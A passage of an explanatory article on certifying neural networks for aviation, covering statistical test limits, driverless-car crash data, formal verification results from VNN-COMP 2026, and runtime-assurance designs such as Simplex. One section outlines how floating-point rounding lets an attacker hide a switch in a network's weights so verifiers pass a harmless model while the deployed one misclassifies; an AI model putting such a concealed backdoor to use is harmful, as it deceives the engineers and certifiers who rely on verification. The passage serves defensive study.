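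That is encouraging for fairly common failures. But a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre of a normal distribution, and the most extreme of 3,000 samples typically lies about 3.4 from it. The samples can't show whether the scores still follow a normal distribution at six standard deviations, and Levy and Perl accept that scores don't always follow one at all.

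### Twelve images of one sign

System design can make the target for each image much less strict, because an aircraft seldom has to act on a single image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a system that uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warn the crew. The pilots are also watching for signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition. Under the safety assessment, the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

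The detector gets 12 images of the sign while there is still time to stop, and it reports the sign if it finds it in at least six. It fails only if it misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *m*) *p*ᵐ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from *m* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1 the result is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, and it reaches the limit at about *p* = 0.124. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would therefore be good enough.

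But consecutive images are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light, through the same lens, a fraction of a second apart. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera on 1% of taxi operations, and the network then misses the sign in 90% of images. On all other operations, it misses the sign in about 9% of images. The average miss rate per image is still 10%, but the detector fails on nearly every operation with low sun, so it misses about 1% of signs, 50 times the limit.

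Pai accepts that the images are dependent but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set targets, as long as they verify the detector on realistic sequences. This verification matters because, as in the low-sun example, a detector can meet the target for single images and still fail the one for taxi operations. If each taxi operation counts as one sample, 95% confidence requires about 15,000 operations without a missed sign, which would be a large but feasible test.

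The test is possible because the failure condition is minor. If missing a runway were catastrophic and the limit were 10⁻⁹ per approach, engineers would need to test about 3 billion approaches, no matter how many images the system combined. Pai also notes that his calculation leaves out false alarms, so the targets are more lenient than they should be.

### A generalisation bound

A network that makes some errors can't pass a zero-failure test, so engineers need another way to decide how far to trust its measured error rate. A generalisation bound limits how much the error rate on new inputs can differ from the rate on a given set of data. Pai uses one called Hoeffding's inequality. If *R* is the true error rate and *R̂* is the rate measured on *n* images, then

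P(|*R* − *R̂*| > *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²)

To keep this probability below *δ*, engineers need

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Pai chooses *δ* = 0.001 and a margin *ε* of 0.012, half the distance between the target of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. These values require 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in no more than 10% of them, engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%.

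The bound assumes that the images are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the images in operation, and that the developers finished the network before using them. It assumes nothing about how the network works, so it applies widely but requires many images. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A margin of 10⁻⁵ would take about 38 billion, whereas about 690,000 images without an error would be enough to support an error rate below 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence.

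If developers calculate the bound from the training images instead, it can become useless. Training selects weights that fit those images, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have produced. With *N* possible networks, ln(2/*δ*) becomes ln(2*N*/*δ*). A million weights of 32 bits each have 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and with 100,000 training images the margin is about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. For a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each and a million training images, the margin would be about 0.05.

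Other bounds are tighter, but the MLEAP project had similar trouble when it applied several of them to its aviation tasks. Galibert and colleagues got precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks, which developers normally use for camera images. They also warn that some measures in the literature correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better score can perform worse on new data. For a large network, a separate test set is still more useful evidence than these bounds.

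### When operation differs from the test

All these figures depend on the component receiving the same mix of inputs in operation as in the test. Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. If 1% of images are foggy, its overall error rate is 0.15%. At an airport where 20% are foggy, its error rate is 1.1%, about seven times as high.

Developers who know both rates can calculate the new figure before the aircraft goes there. Engineers can compare what the aircraft's sensors record in service with the distributions that Werner and colleagues add to the table. Pai suggests also stating how long the developers expect the mix of inputs to remain stable.

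None of this helps with a condition that nobody thought to list. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The developers had trained it on images of the Robinson R66 helicopter, whose rotor pylon is shaped rather like a cone. Test data could fully cover a table of weather, lighting and distances without including a traffic cone.

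### Why testing can't make a network look fault-free

Strigini and Povyakalo's argument starts from a belief that the software has no dangerous fault, so it is no help with a perception network that has already made errors. More testing only gives a better estimate of an error rate that isn't zero. If a network makes 10 errors on 10,000 independent images, its measured error rate is 0.1%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.17%. A test on 100 times as many images, with the same proportion of errors, lowers the limit to 0.105%, and further testing can't bring it below 0.1% unless the network makes errors less often.

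Developers can retrain the network on the images it got wrong. But retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it may cause errors on images it used to get right. The developers also need new test images, since the old ones have become training data.

An assessor could apply the argument to a rarer event, such as losing the runway for ten seconds, which may never have happened in testing. The assessor would then need a good reason to believe that such a loss can't happen. Errors on single images make that harder to believe, because whatever causes one could last ten seconds.

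### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars, which rely on learned components to interpret their surroundings, have now covered enough distance to provide statistical evidence. That seemed a long way off in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published *Driving to Safety*. The paper used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

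Since then, companies have put driverless cars into service and recorded the miles they drive. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, counts 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers the first 56.7 million. It found that the largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano and several of his co-authors work for Waymo.

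The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has since made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies have to report even slight contact involving a driverless car, but human drivers often don't report such contact. To account for this, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

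TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance. Misjudged crash descriptions could change the percentage, but only large-scale errors would reverse the result.

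The result may not carry over to other places or conditions. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the same study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a matched comparison by Abdel-Aty and Ding, in which accidents with automated vehicles were less likely than accidents with human drivers in most situations but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk. That comparison also included cars with driver assistance, so the figure is not specific to Waymo's cars.

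Measuring the rate of rare events still requires driving very long distances. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles that Waymo drove, and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess the death rate, but their figure assumes a single unchanging system and no deaths, and Waymo's miles come from many software versions.

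Driverless cars can be judged statistically mainly because human drivers, with whom they are compared, crash fairly often. Human drivers have 4.06 crashes per million miles, or about 10⁻⁴ per hour at 25 miles per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car's crash rate is lower takes about 740,000 miles without a crash, and Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If the car does crash occasionally, the comparison takes more miles but is still practical. Even the human death rate, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at that speed, is 270 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour that the FAA sets for a single catastrophic failure condition. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, Waymo's fleet would have to drive about 75 billion miles without a failure, which would take about 360 years at its current rate.

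## What can be proved about a neural network

Testing estimates how often a network is wrong, but it can't rule out an error on an input nobody tried. A proof can rule out errors on every input in a stated set. The developer supplies a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a property *P*, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that *f(x)* satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*. If the claim is false, the verifier should find an *x* in *X* for which *f(x)* violates *P*.

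A frozen network's code is simple enough to analyse, except for the nonlinear step after each weighted sum.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero. One neuron outputs the gap between the readings and the other outputs zero, so *y* can't exceed 1.

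To prove this, a verifier could start with ranges, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary code. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. That is true but too loose, because the ranges don't record that the two neurons can't both be positive. The verifier can fix this by splitting the inputs into two cases:

| Quantity | All inputs | Only *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ | Only *x*₁ < *x*₂ |
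|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| *y* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases *y* is at most 1, and together the cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the developer had claimed that *y* is at most 0.9, splitting into more cases would not have proved it, and the verifier should have returned a counterexample such as *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.

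### Keeping the number of cases down

When each neuron is fixed as either positive or zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each neuron that could be either can double the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many combinations are impossible, like the one in which both neurons of the example are positive, but no known shortcut works for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it one of a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of neurons. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine thousands of such conditions so that it can reach a certain output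 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Practical verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using linear bounds in place of ranges. If a neuron's input *z* lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel, and the property follows without any splitting. Unlike a range, the line records how the neuron's output depends on the inputs.

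The line is exact at both ends of the range but too high in between. At *z* = 0 it gives 0.5, while the neuron outputs 0. In a large network these errors build up from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to prove anything. The verifier then turns to branch-and-bound:

1. Compute a bound for the whole input set. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a neuron that could go either way, or an input with a wide range, and split the set in two.
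3. Compute new bounds for each half, which are tighter because the ranges are narrower.
4. Discard any half for which the bound proves the property, and split the others again.

Splitting on a well-chosen neuron early can determine the states of many others, and a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of cases in parallel. The worst-case running time is still exponential, so a verifier may run out of time before proving a true property.

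### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five kinds of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

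These inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write down properties as inequalities. Earlier developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't show what a network does between the tested points. Katz and colleagues tried ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
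| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time | |
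| 8. With large vertical separation and earlier advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour that the property had wrongly ruled out. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their earlier advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

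Reluplex extends a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the problem into cases for a neuron only after five repairs have failed. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to resolve the rest. On eight simpler properties, Reluplex solved each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three in four hours.

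These times are now out of date. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, PyRAT proved it for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, not counting start-up time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, including property 7, within a limit of about two minutes per task. Newer hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but a factor of several thousand also reflects better algorithms.

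### What verifiers can handle now

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. This somewhat overstates what the field can do, because 1,080 of the tasks came from a sentence-classification benchmark with only about 4,000 weights per network. Without those tasks, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

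The winner's results on individual benchmarks differ widely:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Sensible advice in stated regions | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Bearing-life estimator | 60,000–262,000 | Small input changes have small or expected effects | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer when one or more pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 100% |
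| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same answer when all pixels change slightly | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of a network. The largest network had a perfect score, partly because some of its tasks change only one pixel, so most neurons cannot switch state. The vision transformers are smaller than some of the bearing-life networks, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and the people who set the tasks had removed the easy ones. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1.

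The image properties in the table are local robustness properties. For a given image, the verifier tries to show that changing each pixel by up to a set amount cannot alter the network's answer. For the transformers, the allowed change was 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

The share of solved tasks is also a poor measure of how robust the networks are, because task setters choose tasks to challenge the tools. Ladner and colleagues give more informative figures for six classifiers that researchers trained to make proofs easier. One of them, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, was right on 84% of test images. For 66% of the images, the winning tool could also prove that no change of up to two brightness steps would make the answer wrong. A version trained to withstand eight steps was right on only 57% and provably robust on 35%. Training for robustness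 reduced accuracy here, and a detector that misidentifies four images in ten is no use on an aircraft, even if its answers on the rest are provably robust.

The coding agent Claude Code wrote the runner-up verifier, Vibecheck, over two months, with two researchers directing the work. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks and had no wrong answers counted against it.

### What the properties leave out

A proof of robustness around one image covers only inputs within the permitted range, and the next frame from a moving camera is usually outside it. When the edge of a runway shifts by one pixel, a pixel on the edge may change from dark asphalt to pale grass, a difference of dozens of brightness steps.

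One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, describes the change to the image as camera movement instead, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 tasks. But the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second, taking ten images a second, moves seven metres between images, about 700,000 times as far.

The time a proof takes rises quickly with the size of the region. Around one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took six seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each input value, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs, but this worked only on small networks.

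Even a larger region wouldn't be enough for a camera. An engineer wants a pedestrian detector to report a pedestrian in every image that contains one. As with runways, nobody has a formula for "contains a pedestrian", so nobody can give the verifier the set *X*. The competition's object-detection benchmark starts from images whose objects are already labelled, and the verifier has to determine whether the detector still finds the object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 tasks. These proofs don't show whether the detector will find a pedestrian in an unlabelled image.

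When there is no formula for the set, a second network can define it. In another benchmark, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the network being verified estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. It tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The winner solved 20 of 21 tasks, even though the networks have up to 68 million weights, because only the five inputs vary.

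This is an advance on changing pixels because the property now concerns distance, which an engineer cares about. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces snow, or produces it unrealistically, the proof does not apply to a real camera in snow. Someone has to show that the generator covers the operational design domain, and that evidence would again come from test data.

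### Putting the aircraft into the proof

Even a correct property of every output may not keep an aircraft safe, because each output changes the next input. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing *p* metres to the right of the centre line, and a network moves it *N(p)* metres to the left before the next step. The new position is

*p*′ = *p* − *N(p)*

An engineer might prove that the network always steers towards the line. A network that computes *N(p)* = 3*p* has this property, but its commands are too large. An aircraft that starts two metres to the right of the line will be four metres to the left after one step, eight metres to the right after two, and off the taxiway soon after.

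To rule this out, the verifier needs a model of how the aircraft moves. If the taxiway extends five metres either side of the line, the engineer can ask whether *p* − *N(p)* lies between −5 and 5 for every *p* between −5 and 5. The equation of motion becomes an extra layer of the network, so this is an ordinary verification question. If the answer is yes, an aircraft that starts on the taxiway is still on it after one step, and therefore after any number of steps.

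Several competition benchmarks work this way:

- Cersyve covers control tasks with two to six quantities describing the system's state. Each network includes the controller and the equations of motion, and the verifier has to show that a system inside a safe region stays there. Three tools solved all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six.
- LSNC-ReLU concerns a simplified two-dimensional drone. The verifier has to show that a certain quantity, which behaves rather like energy, keeps falling until the drone settles. Two tools solved all 80 tasks, proving 68.
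- LinearizeNN combines an image generator with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The verifier checks that the steering command stays close to a simple linear formula, which is much easier to combine with equations of motion than the network is. Nine tools solved all 60 tasks.

These networks are small, and the proofs depend on the accuracy of the models of motion. In the drone benchmark, the model of motion is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the drone's equations. A proof about this model applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the model and the drone.

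A safe region of this kind can be hard to find, and the alternative is reachability analysis, which starts with a set of possible positions and computes where they could lead, one step at a time. Its errors can grow with every step. Suppose *N(p)* = *p*/2, so the aircraft halves its distance from the line each time, and it starts between one and two metres to the right. An analysis with ranges puts *N(p)* between 0.5 and 1, and therefore the new position between 0 and 1.5 metres, when it is actually between 0.5 and 1. The computed range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it is 58 metres wide, while the true range is about a millimetre wide. Linear bounds would handle this example easily, but real equations of motion also contain turns and products of speeds and angles, which make the errors grow again.

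Katz and colleagues left open whether following the ACAS Xu networks' advice would prevent collisions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that later researchers used reachability analysis to prove collision avoidance for two simplified open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, one horizontal and one vertical. In the horizontal system, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of several methods for this problem, in which no tool was both complete (able to prove every true property) and able to scale to larger networks.

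### When a verified property turns out to be false

Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, while the network on the aircraft rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference can produce counterexamples to a "proved" property. They used a verifier called MIPVerify on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and searched in three steps:

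1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just called it robust, so that a tiny further change in brightness would have reversed the verdict.
2. They had the verifier find the worst permitted change to that image, where the correct class was barely ahead.
3. They altered the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the real software gave the wrong answer.

The search had to treat each implementation separately, because five ways of computing the same layer on ordinary and graphics processors rounded differently.

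Such inputs are contrived and would rarely come up by accident. Proving a margin would exclude them. If the verifier proves that the correct class always leads by at least 0.001, and rounding changes each score by less than 0.0005, the lead can't disappear. But a proof needs a limit on rounding error that holds for every input, not just for samples like those Valot and colleagues ran.

Rounding can also make the verifier itself wrong. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a verifier's solver in 2021. Szász and colleagues instead build networks that behave differently depending on the computer. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 instead of 1. An attacker can build such a sum into the weights and use the result as a switch. A verifier that uses the exact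 value analyses a harmless network, while the deployed one misclassifies most inputs. Every verifier Szász and colleagues tested missed this attack.

This matters most to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier. An aircraft developer could probably expose the switch with ordinary tests on the flight computer, because the switch responds to the computer and not to a particular image. This is one more reason to keep such tests after a proof.

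Verifying the code that actually runs, including its rounding, would be a more complete answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that conventional software verifiers don't scale to large networks, so people fall back on models that assume exact arithmetic, or on testing. Jia and Rinard, as well as Szász and colleagues, point to networks that use integers or fixed-point numbers, where rounding is absent or easy to limit.

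Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave answers that were counted as wrong or unsupported. One tool gave 955 such answers, mostly because of a late bug in the way it wrote out counterexamples. The winner gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches don't find them.

Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if its counterexample works. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may be better at these tasks, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the results cannot show whether all 200 proofs are correct.

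Contradictory results sometimes both earn points. On a benchmark about adaptive cruise control for cars, the winner reported 34 proofs among 50 tasks, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. These can't all be right, since 34 and 17 make 51. The organisers penalised nobody, presumably because of a rule for borderline cases. Under that rule, a counterexample still scores if the network's output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, but it doesn't count as refuting another tool's proof.

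A verifier can remove much of this doubt by writing out its proof for a separate checker. For the two sensor readings, the proof would list both cases. When *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and adding *x*₁ ≤ 1 to −*x*₂ ≤ 0 gives *y* ≤ 1. The other case is the same with the readings exchanged. A small program can use exact fractions to confirm that the additions are right and that no case is missing, however the verifier chose its splits. Kind 2, the model checker that Wagner and colleagues studied, produces certificates for the same reason. The proof of a hard property may list millions of cases. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Another option is to prove the verifier itself correct, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a robustness certifier built that way. With either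 approach, the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic would still need separate treatment.

### What EASA and Collins concluded

In a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined where such proofs could fit into certification. The project's example was a network that uses a series of sensor measurements to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error doesn't directly endanger a flight.

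The network's purpose makes its requirements easy to write as formulas. Collins contributed three versions of the network to VNN-COMP, with three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the expected direction when inputs shift in one direction, so that worse readings don't produce a longer predicted life. The third kind requires the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs are within theirs. The last two kinds are much closer to ordinary requirements than robustness to altered pixels is, because an engineer can derive them from how bearings wear.

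EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that formal and statistical methods together can help check data quality. These uses correspond to objectives in EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which EASA describes as not yet definitive guidance. In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) says that Collins had proposed formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for some of those objectives. He compares checking a network near the edge of its operational design domain to the robustness tests that DO-178C requires.

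EASA's main reservation was that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks with many inputs. That is no longer a problem for the bearing networks, since seven tools solved all 62 tasks in 2026. Another benchmark from Collins has 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its tasks, so the results don't show whether the tools can prove a property at that size.

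## How conventional software can bound a learned component

Developers can limit the damage a network's mistakes do even when nobody can prove that the network is always right. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes surrounding the network with conventional software. The network "may still contain surprises", but the software around it must keep them from affecting safety.

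The best-known arrangement of this kind, the Simplex architecture, was invented for upgrading software in factories and defence systems without shutting them down, not for neural networks (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). Running several copies of the software and taking a vote didn't help with upgrades, because the old copies outvoted the new ones if engineers upgraded a minority, and any new bug took over if they upgraded the majority. Simplex instead pairs the new software with a simpler program that can stand in for it. The simpler program meets the same safety requirements but may perform worse.

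### From proposal to takeover

With a learned component, each cycle runs like this:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. A runtime monitor predicts where that command would lead and checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command on.
4. If it couldn't, the switch hands control to the fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods.

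The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without judging whether it is correct, a rule Sha gives in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*.

The safety argument goes one step at a time and doesn't depend on how the network works. The system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, and the monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another such state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while it can still keep the system safe.

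Sha's example from airline service is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft in a state from which the simpler one could take over.

### Stopping before a line

Suppose a network taxis an aircraft using camera images, and the aircraft must stop before a line at the edge of a runway. The monitor takes the line's position from an airport map, and the aircraft's position and speed from satellite navigation and wheel sensors. The fallback applies the brakes, which slow the aircraft by *b* = 2 m/s every second.

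From a speed *v*, braking takes *v*²/(2*b*) metres, or 25 metres at 10 m/s. But a monitor that allowed the aircraft to get that close would act too late. The measurements are already 0.1 seconds old, the next chance to intervene comes 0.1 seconds later, and the brakes need another 0.3 seconds to respond. During those 0.5 seconds the network might be accelerating, at up to *a* = 1 m/s². With *t* = 0.5, the monitor should therefore accept a command only if the distance to the line is greater than

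*vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

At 10 m/s this is 5 + 0.1 + 27.6 = 32.7 metres. A monitor that used 25 metres could let the aircraft stop almost 8 metres beyond the line.

| Speed | Braking distance alone | With the delay, dry surface | With the delay, slippery surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.3 m | 10.2 m | 17.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 25.0 m | 32.7 m | 60.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 56.3 m | 67.7 m | 127.8 m |

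The last column is for brakes that achieve only 1 m/s². If the monitor's boundary was set for a dry surface and the taxiway was slippery, the aircraft could overrun the line by 28 metres. Measurement errors also add to the distance, so if the measured position could be wrong by 5 metres, the boundary has to move back by 5 metres.

In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the network when it is safe to do so, and retrains the network during operation. Returning control is useful, but retraining would invalidate any evidence engineers had gathered about the frozen network.

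### What has to be trusted

The argument requires many assumptions about the rest of the system, but none about the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual division, with a verified monitor, switch and fallback around an unverified main controller. Sha adds that faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the other parts or make them miss their deadlines.

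The physical model needs as much scrutiny as the code. The 2 m/s² figure depends on the tyres, brakes and taxiway surface, so a proof about the software can't support it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, so that the original design no longer works. If a brake fails, for example, every distance in the table is too short.

Even a short monitor can contain mistakes. NASA writes some of its monitors in a specialised language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves each translation correct, and which uncovered several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C function for the sign of a number returned 1 for zero, although Copilot defines it as 0. The tool does not check whether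 the monitor enforces the right limit.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the fallback itself may need less verification if the monitor checks the fallback's plans during operation. The system always holds one complete manoeuvre that has passed the check and ends safely, and carries it out if no newer one passes. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 fighters without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. With this design, safety depends more on the check and on the physical model it uses.

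The network needs less assurance in this arrangement, but the more often it errs, the more reliable the backup must be. If the backup has to intervene once an hour, its sensors, computers and brakes may fail no more than once in a billion interventions for the system to meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it has to intervene once in 1,000 hours, a rate that engineers can measure by testing, one failure in a million interventions is acceptable, provided that the conditions that cause the network's errors don't also disable the backup.

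### Correcting a network from a table

A network with few inputs allows a stricter approach. The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table, so the right answer is known at every point in the table. To build a safety net, developers run the network at all of these points before deployment and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In operation, the software looks for the current situation among the stored corrections and runs the network only if it finds no match. The software therefore gives the correct answer at every point in the table even if the network is poor, though a poorer network requires more stored corrections.

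Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for the two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one giving turn advice and the other climb and descent advice. They trained the networks on every point in the table because the aim was to memorise it rather than generalise from a sample.

| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
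| Points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
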